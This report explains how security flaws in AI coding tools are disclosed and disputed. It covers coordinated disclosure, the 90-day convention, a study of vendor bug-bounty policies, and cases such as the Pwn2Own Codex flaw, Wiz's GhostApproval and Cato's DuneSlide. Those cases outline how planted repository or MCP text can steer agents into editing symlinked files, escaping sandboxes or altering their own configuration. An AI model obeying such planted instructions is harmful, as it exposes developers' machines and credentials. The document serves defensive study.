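# Vulnerability disclosure and postmortems for AI developer tools

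## How is a security flaw in an AI developer tool normally reported and published?

Vulnerability disclosure is the practice of telling a software maker, and later the public, about a security flaw. A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone break a system's security policy, for instance by reading another user's files. In a postmortem, the organisation responsible for a system explains how an incident happened and what it will change. Both practices are much older than today's AI products. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has coordinated vulnerability reports since 1988. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* says that many disputes about disclosure have "no single right answer".

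AI developer tools are a recent addition to the software this process handles. The term covers software that uses a language model to write, run or connect code, and software that the builders of such tools depend on.

### The tools and what they can reach

A coding agent, such as OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, reads files, edits them and runs commands on a developer's behalf. An AI code editor, such as Cursor, puts similar abilities inside the program where the developer writes code. Agent frameworks are libraries for building agents. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. An MCP server is a program that provides one such connection, for example to a database, and MCP toolkits help people write these servers. All of these tools rely on packages, the shared code libraries that developers download from public registries.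 A flaw in a popular package can affect every tool that includes it.

These flaws matter because the tool acts with the developer's own access. OpenAI says that Codex, in its default mode, can read files almost anywhere on the computer and write files in the workspace, the folder where the developer started it. It has no internet access unless the developer allows it. OpenAI's *Codex — full documentation* describes two mechanisms that restrict the agent on a local machine. One is a sandbox, in which the operating system limits what a command can access, and the other is an approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask.

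A developer's computer also tends to hold credentials for other systems. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI Codex vulnerability enabled GitHub token theft via command injection, report finds* (March 2026) described research by BeyondTrust, a company that sells identity and access security. BeyondTrust reported that a flaw in Codex could have exposed tokens for GitHub, the code-hosting service. Someone who steals such a token may be able to read or change code that other people rely on.

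Developers routinely open repositories (project folders with their history) that strangers wrote. The tool should obey the developer's instructions and treat the repository's contents only as material to work on, but ordinary settings files can breach this trust boundary. *CVE-2025-61260* (2026), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, reports that the command-line version of Codex, up to release 0.23.0, loaded a project's own configuration without asking the user. A hostile repository could therefore specify commands that would run as soon as the developer started Codex there.

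Prompt injection breaches the same boundary through the model, which treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction. The model reads the developer's request and the contents of a file as one run of text, with no reliable marker between them, so a sentence in a readme can redirect the agent. One product can have both kinds of flaw. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19593* (2026) describes a flaw in Codex Desktop that did not involve the model and only required the user to open a prepared repository.

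### From discovery to publication

Most vendors ask finders to follow coordinated disclosure, which means reporting the flaw privately, allowing time for a fix, and then publishing. The main alternative is full disclosure, or publishing all technical details whether or not a fix exists. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the work among a finder, a reporter (often the same person), a vendor, the "deployers" who install the fix, and sometimes a coordinator who passes messages between them. In July 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and other agencies from the United States, Japan, the Netherlands and Britain issued advice for vendors, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*. It gives a fair picture of how each step looks when it goes well.

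The finder may be an academic, a hobbyist or a security company. Before testing, a careful finder reads the vendor's disclosure policy, which lists the products open to testing and the methods the vendor forbids. A good policy also contains a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. Some vendors also run a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for valid reports.

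The finder then reports the flaw privately, normally with a summary, a demonstration that it can be exploited and an assessment of the damage it could do. Those involved keep the flaw secret for an agreed period, called an embargo. CISA and its partners warn against long embargoes because attackers may discover the flaw independently, and each additional person who knows about it makes a leak more likely.

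The vendor should acknowledge the report within a set time, and the agencies suggest two to three business days. Staff then triage the report by trying to reproduce the behaviour, deciding whether it is a vulnerability, and ranking it against other work. Whether it counts as a vulnerability depends on the vendor's threat model, which states the attackers and inputs the product is meant to withstand. CERT/CC had seen makers of internet-connected devices badly underestimate how hostile the devices' surroundings would be, and expected makers of AI systems to do the same.

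Triage is often the slowest stage. The Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), a programme of the security company Trend Micro that passes researchers' findings to vendors, published its log of one report about Codex (ZDI, 2026). ZDI sent it to OpenAI on 24 February 2026, and OpenAI acknowledged it the next day. OpenAI asked for clarification on 5 March, received it on 9 March and said on 6 April that it could reproduce the behaviour. A week later, OpenAI rejected the report as outside the scope of its bug bounty and said the flaw was not in the default Codex product. ZDI published the flaw on 28 April without a fix.

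When the vendor accepts a report, it writes a fix and, ideally, lets the finder check it. The agencies also want developers to search their code for other flaws of the same class. The agencies advise against silent patches, which are security fixes shipped without an advisory or a CVE identifier.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifier is a vulnerability's number in a public catalogue. Scanners and alerts use it to find affected software. CVE Numbering Authorities issue the identifiers, and many of these organisations are vendors that number flaws in their own products. CISA and its partners favour this arrangement because vendors know their products best, and they want vendors to number the flaws their own staff find as well. It also gives a vendor the first say on whether a flaw in its product enters the catalogue.

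Once the fix is ready, the vendor publishes a security advisory, a notice identifying the flaw, the affected versions and the fix. The finder usually publishes too. Open-source maintainers follow much the same steps, and OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* recommends public disclosure even when the reporter is one of the project's own maintainers, because users still need to act. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017) calls disclosure "a process, not an event", partly because someone has to install the update after publication, whether the product is open-source or commercial.

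### Where the 90 days come from

People who find a flaw commonly give the vendor 90 days to fix it before they publish. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in Google's and other companies' software, made this convention popular. Google Project Zero (2019) recounts that for more than a decade its researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team therefore decided to publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not the vendor had fixed it. It chose 90 days as an ambitious but achievable deadline, so the exact number is a judgement about what vendors can manage.

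Project Zero has since added exceptions and other terms to the rule. A vendor can get an extension if it commits to shipping a fix within 14 days after the deadline. The deadline is seven days for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Since a change announced in Willis (2021), Project Zero has withheld technical details for 30 days after a timely fix so that users can install it. Under a trial that began in July 2025, the team also publishes the vendor's name, the product and the deadline within about a week of reporting a flaw, without technical details (Willis, 2025).

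Few flaws are published without a patch. Between February 2015 and July 2025, Google Project Zero counted 1,927 issues under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within the 90 days and another 238 in the grace period, and the team published the remaining 60 unpatched. No law sets the 90-day deadline, and the 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners lets vendors set a fixed period or negotiate one.

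Project Zero sets deadlines mainly because attackers often find the same bugs as honest researchers. There is some evidence that flaws in AI developer tools are also found more than once. At Pwn2Own Berlin, a ZDI contest that pays researchers for demonstrating new flaws, three entries against coding agents succeeded on the first day, 14 May 2026. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the vendor already knew of the bug in two of the three, one against Codex and one against Claude Code. This does not show that any attacker had found those bugs.

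### An ordinary case: the Codex flaw from Pwn2Own

The third successful entry that day came from five researchers at Compass Security, who won $40,000 for a flaw in Codex that later became CVE-2026-19591. Codex runs some commands immediately and asks the user to approve others. It misread one piece of the syntax of PowerShell, Microsoft's command shell, and so wrongly treated certain commands as safe to run without approval. OpenAI described the consequences in the CVE Program's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026). If a developer opened a malicious repository and Codex followed the instructions in it, Codex could write to a file without approval. If that write changed Codex's own configuration, Codex might later start an MCP server chosen by the attacker, which would run code with the developer's privileges.

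Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex Improper Neutralization of Control Sequences Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) gives a report date of 2 June and a "coordinated public release" on 10 September, 100 days later. The release date in Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI v0.131.0 Release Guide* (2026) and the dates in the CVE record show a different sequence, although the notice's two dates alone suggest that OpenAI overran the 90-day convention.

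| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 May | Compass Security demonstrates the flaw in Berlin |
| 18 May | OpenAI ships version 0.131.0 of the Codex command-line tool, with the fix |
| 2 June | ZDI's recorded date for its report to OpenAI |
| 12 August | OpenAI reserves the CVE identifier |
| 1 September | OpenAI publishes the CVE record |
| 2 September | CISA adds a severity score to the record |
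| 10 September | ZDI publishes its advisory |

OpenAI fixed the command-line tool four days after the demonstration and two weeks before the formal report, so it evidently already knew of the problem, most likely from the contest. OpenAI published its record nine days before ZDI published its advisory. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) gives the same report and release dates for a different Codex flaw, so the 100 days probably reflect ZDI's handling of the contest as a batch more than the difficulty of this bug.

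Telling users was the slow part. Users of the command-line tool could install the fix from 18 May, but it took another 106 days for a public CVE record to show that the fix closed a security hole. Under Project Zero's rule, the details would have been published 30 days after the fix, in mid-June.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10. Its base score combines how easily an attacker could use the flaw with how much a successful attack would harm confidentiality, integrity and availability. OpenAI published its record without a score, and CISA supplied 8.8, which counts as high. CISA judged that an attack could come over a network, had low complexity, needed no existing account and required some action by the user. It also judged that an attack could do serious harm to all three. The CVSS formula converts these judgments to about 2.8 for ease of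 attack and 5.9 for impact, then rounds the sum up to 8.8.

The score depends heavily on the scorer's judgment. If the scorer had decided that the attack needed no action by the user, the same formula would give 9.8. OpenCVE lists that score for the Codex Desktop flaw that involved no model, even though its victim also had to open a prepared repository. Rating the Pwn2Own flaw "low complexity" is also generous, because the agent had to follow the planted instructions, the write had to succeed, and Codex had to load the altered settings later. On macOS and Linux, the user also needed a separately installed copy of PowerShell, and the default sandbox could still block the write.

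A flaw can have a high base score even when an attack is unlikely. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026) lists the same 8.8 score with an estimated chance of exploitation below 1%, and CISA recorded no known exploitation when it scored the flaw.

### Advisory, write-up and postmortem

Three kinds of document can follow a flaw, and readers easily confuse them. A vendor publishes an advisory so that users can act. In the Codex case, OpenAI's CVE record served as the advisory. It listed the affected versions of each product, the version to install, and a workaround for people who could not update yet, which was to stay away from untrusted repositories and keep the sandbox on. Developers of other tools can also learn the type of mistake from it, in this case an approval check that interpreted a command differently from the shell that would run it. ZDI also calls its notice an advisory, though ZDI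 is a coordinator and not the vendor. The notice has only a few sentences on the flaw itself, but it adds a useful timeline.

A finder's write-up explains how someone discovered the flaw and why the attack works. Google Project Zero publishes this kind of detail because it helps defenders test whether a fix is complete and prompts work on whole classes of bug and on better sandboxes. For someone building a rival coding agent, the write-up is usually the most instructive of the three. But an outsider cannot see how the vendor made its design decisions, and many authors work for companies, such as Trend Micro, that sell protection against the flaws they describe. Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the weaknesses in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor to overpowered developer tools and misplaced trust between agents and users. That diagnosis fits the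 Codex record well, but it comes from the contest's organiser, not from the three vendors.

Only the responsible organisation can write a full postmortem, because only it has the internal history: who reviewed the code, which tests existed, what monitoring detected and how staff responded. Postmortems usually follow incidents that harmed users, so a flaw that researchers report before it does harm may never get one. CERT/CC advises everyone involved in a disclosure to note what worked and what failed and to use those lessons in development, but a vendor can do this without publishing anything. For the Pwn2Own flaw, a postmortem could explain why Codex relied on its own reading of PowerShell's syntax to decide what was safe. It could also explain why no test caught the difference between that reading and PowerShell's own from version 0.72.0 to version 0.130.0, the first and last that OpenAI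 lists as affected.

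## Which AI vendors accept vulnerability reports, and for which flaws?

About two-thirds of AI vendors offer a way to report flaws privately, but fewer than one in five tell finders how they treat flaws specific to AI. These figures come from *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025), a University of Edinburgh study of 264 AI vendors' public disclosure policies as of August 2025. The study appeared at the USENIX Security 2026 conference.

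### How the study worked

The researchers started from product lists that Gartner, a market research company, keeps for buyers. They chose nine categories, including AI code assistants, generative AI models and data science platforms, and merged each company's products into one entry. They then searched for each company's policy in security.txt files (a standard way for a website to state where to report flaws), on three bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found 168 policy documents. For the other 96 companies, they found neither a policy nor an email address for security reports.

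The researchers sorted the text of the documents into 15 elements, such as scope, rewards and safe harbour. Only 48 vendors mentioned AI flaws, so the detailed analysis covers only those vendors. To check reliability, two researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816 (a measure that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement).

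The researchers also compared archived versions of the 48 policies and found 205 AI-related changes between 2018 and August 2025. The earliest was in December 2018, when the travel site Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bug bounty. The researchers date the next to 2020, when Asana, which makes work-management software, listed prompt injection as eligible, but that date is doubtful because the term only came into use in 2022. Seven companies changed their AI terms in 2023, and at least twenty did in 2024. More than half of the changes concerned which products and flaws were in scope, and additions outnumbered exclusions two to one.

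### Who accepts reports

Of the 264 vendors, 40% ran a bug bounty and 16% accepted reports under a written policy without paying for them. Another 21 vendors, or 8%, gave only a contact address. The remaining 36% had no public channel. Piao and colleagues suggest that many of these vendors are young companies that have put growth ahead of security processes. Among companies that provide AI models, 8% had no channel, compared with 68% of those selling data science and machine learning platforms.

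The researchers sorted the vendors into three profiles by how they treat AI flaws:

- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, explained which AI flaws they wanted to hear about and often supplied testing guides or severity ratings. Another 29, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, added AI products or flaw types to their existing lists with little explanation. The last eight, including OpenAI and GitHub, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.
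- **Silent (115 vendors).** These had a policy or a contact address but did not mention AI flaws. Cursor was one of them.
- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these explicitly refused reports about AI. The other 96 were the companies with no channel.

The third label is somewhat misleading, since 93% of the "restrictive" vendors had published no policy rather than refused anything, which could reflect neglect as easily as a decision. Silence is also hard to interpret because a vendor can accept an AI flaw under general terms written for ordinary software.

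### Which flaws are in scope

The researchers counted 140 instances where a policy names a specific type of AI flaw as in or out of scope. The table gives their counts for the types that matter most here. The percentages are calculated from these counts because the paper's text gives two different figures for some types.

| Type of flaw | In scope | Out of scope | Share in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
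| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Getting around authorisation | 8 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction (copying a model by querying it) | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning (corrupting what a model learns from) | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking (talking a model out of its safety rules) | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (false statements by a model) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

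Among vendors whose policies mention prompt injection, a fairly high share accept reports of it, but at most ten of the 264 vendors had said in writing that they would.

Vendors were most willing to accept flaws defined by the harm they cause, such as exposing another customer's data. They were less willing to accept flaws named for a technique or for the content of a model's answer. Piao and colleagues offer two interpretations. One is that AI flaws need no special treatment, so a vendor should fix a leak of private data whether the attacker used a database query or a prompt. The other is that AI flaws need their own policies, because engineers cannot patch a model the way they patch a line of code.

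For coding agents, the first interpretation works well in practice. Suppose a finder shows that a hostile repository can make an agent send a developer's files to a stranger. The finder could report this flaw as unauthorised access to data or as prompt injection. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted it, while prompt injection was excluded in four of 14 mentions, so a finder has good reason to describe the consequence first.

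### Why vendors exclude some flaws

The most common objection, from eight vendors, was that a finder could not show enough security impact. Seven vendors regarded the behaviour as normal for a language model. Five objected that the behaviour could not be reproduced consistently, a real difficulty because models can answer the same input differently each time. Four accepted the risk because they considered it low. GitHub, one of the four, called this a "security/usability trade-off". Two said they had no way to patch the problem. OpenAI, for example, argued that model issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

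Google said it excluded jailbreaks because they affect only the user's own session and because preventing all of them may be impossible. The first reason does not apply to prompt injection in a coding agent, where someone other than the affected developer writes the hostile text. The second does, since no vendor has a reliable way to make a model ignore every planted instruction.

The phrase in the study's title comes from Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*. Google distinguishes a vulnerability, which has a loophole that needs fixing, from an "abuse risk", which comes with a useful feature. For an abuse risk, Google would often keep the feature and add protections against misuse at scale. An agent's ability to run commands is such a feature, because developers want it and attackers can misuse it. Vendors and finders often disagree about whether a particular report describes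 a vulnerability or an abuse risk.

Much of what vendors exclude has little to do with developer tools. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation accounted for 41% of the publicly reported AI incidents the researchers examined, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports about such content. The researchers recommend that vendors track these problems through separate safety channels rather than bug bounties.

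### Legal protection and rewards

Among policies that mentioned AI, 67% offered a safe harbour and 65% committed the vendor to a response time, compared with 18% and 31% of the other policies. Mentioning AI probably does not cause either difference, because Piao and colleagues note that companies with more developed policies were more likely to mention it. Even so, a vendor that has not written about AI flaws has usually not promised to refrain from legal action against finders.

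Only 33 bug bounties accepted AI flaws and published their rewards for them. Of these, 20 paid the same for AI flaws as for other flaws of the same severity, nine paid more and four paid less. None of the nine paid more for an AI flaw than its top reward for a conventional one. The higher pay often reflected the vendor's decision to class its AI products as core assets.

The study has two limits that matter for developer tools. Gartner's lists favour established commercial products, whereas volunteers maintain many MCP servers and packages. The researchers also counted each company once, under its most basic product, so a company that sells both a model and a coding agent appears only as a model provider. As a result, readers cannot use the figures for each category to compare makers of coding agents with other vendors.

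A written policy is also weak evidence of how a company behaves. A vendor can reject a valid report despite its welcoming policy, and the lack of a policy doesn't prevent a vendor from fixing a flaw within a day. The researchers could not see inside private programmes and did not test whether vendors kept their promises.

### What the main vendors accept

Microsoft and Cursor, which both make coding tools, had very different published terms at the time of the study. Microsoft had revised its AI terms more often than any other vendor, mainly to refine its grading and rewards, and it published a separate severity table for AI systems. Cursor's policy did not mention AI flaws, although Cursor had already patched one and published an advisory about it. In that flaw, a prompt injection led Cursor's agent to run arbitrary code. A finder could infer from the advisory that Cursor took such reports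 seriously, but could not tell from the policy how Cursor would grade another.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and GitHub have all changed their programmes since August 2025.

**Anthropic.** On 7 May 2026 Anthropic (2026) closed its earlier disclosure programme to new reports and directed finders to its bug bounty on HackerOne. The bounty policy, dated the same day, covers flaws in infrastructure and code. It excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, though Anthropic gives an email address for them. The policy does not name prompt injection, so a finder would presumably have to show that the injected text defeated a security control or exposed data.

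The policy includes two notes about Claude Code. Anthropic was working on a broad fix for flaws that bypass the permission prompt for running commands, and it expected to close many new reports of such flaws as duplicates. In the mode that accepts edits automatically, Claude Code can change any file in the current folder. If other software later runs one of those files, Anthropic holds the user who turned on the mode responsible.

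The only award amount in the text of Anthropic's policy is a discretionary $100, for reports that lead Anthropic to document a risk or a third party to make a fix. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days and not to sue researchers it judges to be acting in good faith. It supports publication but asks researchers not to disclose anything until it gives written permission. The policy sets no deadline for giving that permission, though it also refers researchers to HackerOne's general disclosure guidelines.

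Anthropic handles jailbreaks through a separate programme, the Model Safety Bug Bounty. It admits researchers by application and requires them to sign a non-disclosure agreement. In an earlier round, on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards across many forbidden questions.

**OpenAI** has changed its position on prompt injection more clearly than the other vendors. At the time of the study, its standing public bug bounty paid nothing for reports about model behaviour, although the company also ran invitation-only campaigns on particular harms. In March 2026 it opened a Safety Bug Bounty for problems that pose a real risk of harm even if they do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme accepts reports of attacks in which an attacker's text takes over a victim's agent and makes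 it do something harmful or leak sensitive information. Ordinary jailbreaks remain out of scope.

OpenAI requires the attack to work at least 50% of the time, so finders know how reproducible it must be. This threshold is high, since an instruction that succeeds one time in five could still harm many developers if an attacker planted it in a popular repository.

The reward depends heavily on whether OpenAI classifies a flaw as a safety or a security issue. Quinn, writing for the technology site DIGIT, reported that the safety programme covers Codex and pays at most $7,500. OpenAI raised the maximum for its older security bounty from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, and increased most of that bounty's other rewards in November 2026. In *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that a critical flaw in a core product such as Codex can now earn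 a base reward of up to $30,000. Exceptional critical findings can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses. OpenAI's staff can move a report between the two programmes, so a finder may not know at first which scale applies.

OpenAI (2025) also published rules for assigning CVE identifiers. The rules cover only flaws that outsiders report, whereas CISA and its partners advise vendors to assign identifiers to flaws their own staff find too.

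**Google** launched a bug bounty for its AI products in October 2025, having previously covered them under its abuse programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* says the move gave researchers more clarity on scope and rewards. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues as out of scope, but the programme is broader than this suggests. The eligible categories described in *Google will pay you up to $30,000 in rewards to find bugs* include bypassing access controls to extract data and persistently manipulating an AI product's context, and a prompt injection could do either. Rewards run from $500 to $30,000, and TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* places Jules, Google's coding agent, in a lower tier than its flagship products.

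A year later, Google temporarily stopped taking reports of product vulnerabilities through a different route, its bug bounty for open-source software. It had received a surge of automated submissions, many of them invalid (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

**GitHub**, the Microsoft subsidiary that makes the Copilot coding assistant, split its bug bounty in two because its queue of reports was growing. For reports made from 27 July 2026, it pays invited researchers three to four times as much as everyone else (GitHub, 2026).

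| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

Before GitHub cut its public bounties, any researcher could earn $20,000 to $30,000 or more for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). One critical finding, or seven low ones, now qualifies a researcher for the invited group. Researchers without a track record on HackerOne can make up to four submissions while they establish one. That limit is enough for someone with one serious discovery, but it penalises a beginner whose first few reports are mistaken.

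GitHub had already tightened its standards for vulnerability reports in May 2026. It allows researchers to use AI tools but holds them responsible for reproducing the flaw and demonstrating its impact before they submit. It also set out which risks it expects users to manage themselves. According to a summary by daily.dev, a news site for developers, these include cloning a malicious repository. Many attacks on coding agents begin with that step.

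## Why do vendors reject some reports as outside their threat model?

A vendor that rejects a report as outside its threat model usually accepts that the attack works. It says the product is not meant to prevent the attack, often because the user took a step that made it possible, such as opening a stranger's repository or installing an extension. In early 2026 Anthropic rejected two widely reported findings for this reason. Cursor rejected another but reversed its decision three days later.

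### One flaw, six vendors

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz on 8 July 2026, is useful for comparing vendors because Wiz reported the same problem to six of them. Its researchers used a symbolic link, a file that points to another file elsewhere on the computer. Attackers have abused such links for decades.

In the attack, a repository contains a symbolic link with a harmless name and instructions to edit it. When the developer asks the agent to set up the project, the agent follows those instructions and changes the file the link points to, which may control access to the developer's computer. Some of the tools asked for approval first, but their prompts showed only the link's name.

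| Product | What the user saw | Outcome by 8 July 2026 | Days from report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | An undo button, after the edit | Fixed, with a CVE identifier | 83 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt naming only the link | Fixed, CVE identifier under consideration | 85 |
| Cursor | A prompt naming only the link | Fixed, with a CVE identifier | 98 |
| Augment | No prompt | No completed fix | 146, still open |
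| Windsurf | Accept and reject buttons, after the edit | No completed fix | 128, still open |
| Claude Code | A prompt naming only the link | Closed as outside the threat model | 1, to the refusal |

The 98-day figure for Cursor is probably too high. Wiz dates the fix to 5 June but also says it came in version 3.0, which Cursor released on 2 April according to *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), an account of related flaws by the head of research at the security company Cato Networks. Users could therefore install the fix after 34 days. The 98 days run to 5 June, when the flaw received its CVE identifier.

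The six tools failed in different ways. Amazon Q and Windsurf changed the file before the user could object, and Augment never asked, so their vendors could not point to the user's approval as an excuse. The closest comparison is between Claude Code, Cursor and Antigravity, which all asked for approval first but named the wrong file. Cursor and Google fixed this behaviour in their tools, but Anthropic refused to treat it as a vulnerability in Claude Code.

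Wiz writes that "the majority of vendors" chose to fix the problem, but its table shows that three of the six did. Wiz also has a commercial interest, since it sells a product that detects the attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes that Google owns Wiz, so one of the six vendors is Wiz's parent company.

### Does approval count as consent?

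Anthropic's argument, as Wiz quotes it, is that the user must confirm that they trust a folder before Claude Code starts work in it, and then approves the edit. Anthropic concluded that its threat model does not cover a user who does both in a folder containing a malicious link.

Wiz replied that consent needs accurate information. It called consent "formally present but substantively empty" when the prompt names a harmless settings file but the edit changes something else, because the user has agreed to a different action from the one the agent performs.

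Anthropic's own advisories undermine the first half of its argument. OSV's *CVE-2026-55607* describes a flaw that let an attacker escape Claude Code's sandbox. The attacker could exploit it reliably only if the user cloned a malicious repository and ran Claude Code on it. Anthropic still accepted the flaw and fixed it in version 2.1.163, so opening a hostile folder does not by itself make the user responsible for what follows.

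Anthropic has taken responsibility for other flaws involving symbolic links. Eight days before Wiz's report, it published an advisory about links that bypassed a user's own rules. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25724* (2026) explains that Claude Code could use a link to read a file the user had forbidden it to read. OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* covers a case even closer to GhostApproval, in which Claude Code followed a link and wrote outside the project without asking. The main difference in Wiz's case was that the user had clicked to approve, so Anthropic's rejection of the report depends almost entirely on what that click meant.

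Anthropic had already accepted once that an unclear prompt can be a vulnerability by itself. Until September 2025, Claude Code asked users whether they trusted the files in a folder but did not properly explain that answering yes let it execute those files without further confirmation. Anthropic rewrote the warning and issued an advisory, which GitLab's *GHSA-ph6w-f82w-28w6* (2025) lists with a severity score of 8.8.

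The 2025 advisory also contains the best argument for Anthropic's position. Since the change, users have seen a warning that trusting a folder lets Claude Code run the files in it. An attacker who controls a trusted folder may therefore have an easier way to run code than a disguised link. If so, the link gives the attacker little beyond what the user has already granted.

A researcher who reported a similar problem in November 2026, in Claude Code's extension for Microsoft's code editor VS Code, challenged this reasoning. According to 송 (2026), in *클로드 코드 VS코드 확장, 승인 창에 심볼릭 링크 목적지 안 보여줘*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, the researcher asked why the extension requests approval for links leading out of the folder, which implies that a boundary exists, if opening the folder already means trusting them.

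The researcher added that a folder's contents can change after the user has trusted it. If an attacker takes over one engineer's account and puts a link in a shared repository, colleagues receive it the next time they sync their copies. They trusted the project before the link was added, and nothing prompts them to reconsider.

Anthropic closed the November report as informative. According to 송, the company told the researcher that the approval prompt was sufficient protection and that the details shown in it were not part of the security control. This position goes further than Anthropic's reply to Wiz and is hard to reconcile with its engineers' practice. According to Anthropic's *Changelog*, Claude Code began showing certain commands in full in version 2.1.113, from April 2026, "closing a UI-spoofing vector". An earlier entry describes a fix to a permission prompt that had hidden part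 of a command.

Wiz's position also has weaknesses. Wiz did not test whether developers would refuse an edit if the approval prompt named the real file, and people who approve dozens of edits a day may not read the path. Wiz also argues that the agents identified the dangerous file in their reasoning while the prompt concealed it, but it attributes the same sentence of reasoning to both Claude Code and Augment. One attribution may be an editing error. The argument still holds, because ordinary software can determine where a link leads without a model.

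On balance, Wiz has the better case. Even careful users can't protect themselves unless the prompt names the right file, though naming it won't make people careful. The fix also adds no interruptions, because the tool already shows a prompt and only the wording has to change.

### Did Claude Code already warn users?

Anthropic and Wiz also disagree about what Claude Code did in February. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 onwards find the link's real target and warn the user. When Wiz asked whether its report had led to the change, Anthropic declined to comment. On 7 July, the day before Wiz published, Anthropic said that the warning had followed an internal review and shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz sent its report. It also said that the refusal to comment had been an automatic reply from its triage system.

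The two accounts cannot both be complete, because 2.1.42 came after 2.1.32. Anthropic dates version 2.1.42 to 13 February and the next listed release to 16 February. Wiz reported on 14 February, so 2.1.42, the version it names, was the newest available.

The changelog lists twelve changes in version 2.1.32, none of which concerns links or permission prompts. The entries through 2.1.42 do not mention such a warning either. NewReleases' *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.32*, copied about a day after the release, has the same twelve items, so Anthropic did not delete a relevant line afterwards.

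A missing changelog entry is weak evidence, since vendors leave many changes out of their release notes, including security hardening. A later entry suggests one way both accounts could be true. Version 2.1.49, released five days after Wiz's report, added reasons to some prompts about unsafe paths, replacing what the changelog calls "a bare prompt with no context". Claude Code may already have detected some risky paths in early February and asked for approval without explaining why. This is a guess, since the entry does not mention links.

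Anthropic's first reply is also hard to reconcile with its later one. If the person handling the report had known about the warning, they could have told Wiz that the newest version already had it. Instead, Anthropic argued that the scenario was the user's responsibility. Either that person did not know about the warning, or Wiz's test bypassed it.

Both sides agree that later versions of the command-line tool warn the user. The public record neither confirms nor refutes Anthropic's date for the first warning. Someone could probably settle this by running versions 2.1.32 and 2.1.42 on the repository Wiz describes. A May 2026 finding by the security company Adversa AI does not help, because it concerned approval of a copy command rather than the prompt for edits.

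By the time of the November dispute, the command-line tool displayed a link's real destination, but the researcher said that the VS Code extension, with more than 30 million installations, still did not in version 2.1.322. Someone who had read only that Claude Code warns about links might have relied on a protection that their version lacked.

### Cursor's reversal on DuneSlide

Cursor also rejected a report at first. On 19 February 2026, Cato Networks reported two flaws, which it later named DuneSlide, in the sandbox where Cursor runs its agent's commands. Hostile text from an MCP server or a web search could steer the agent into writing outside the project. Ravia explains that the agent could then disable the sandbox, so that later commands ran without restrictions.

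Cursor rejected the report four days later. According to Ravia, Cursor said that its threat model did not cover misuse of MCP servers, even when the server was standard and harmless. Cato then wrote directly to Cursor's security team, which reopened both issues on 26 February. Cursor 3.0 fixed them on 2 April, 42 days after the first report.

Ravia's timeline lists no new technical evidence between Cursor's refusal and its reversal. Most likely, people with more security expertise reviewed the same report and judged it differently. If so, the refusal reflected Cursor's triage more than its considered view of what the product should withstand.

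The original reasoning also treated two risks as one. A user might install a malicious MCP server, or might connect a server from a reputable supplier through which strangers may be able to send text. Ravia's example of the second is the official server for Linear, a project-tracking service. Cursor could reasonably let customers decide which suppliers to trust, but it had much less reason to exclude strangers' text from its threat model, because Ravia describes the sandbox as a way to stop simple prompt injections from taking over the computer.

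The two flaws received CVE identifiers in June, with severity scores of 9.8. Ravia argues that an attack needs no specific action by the user, although the user must make a request that leads the agent to the hostile text. Counting that request as user action would have lowered the scores to 8.8.

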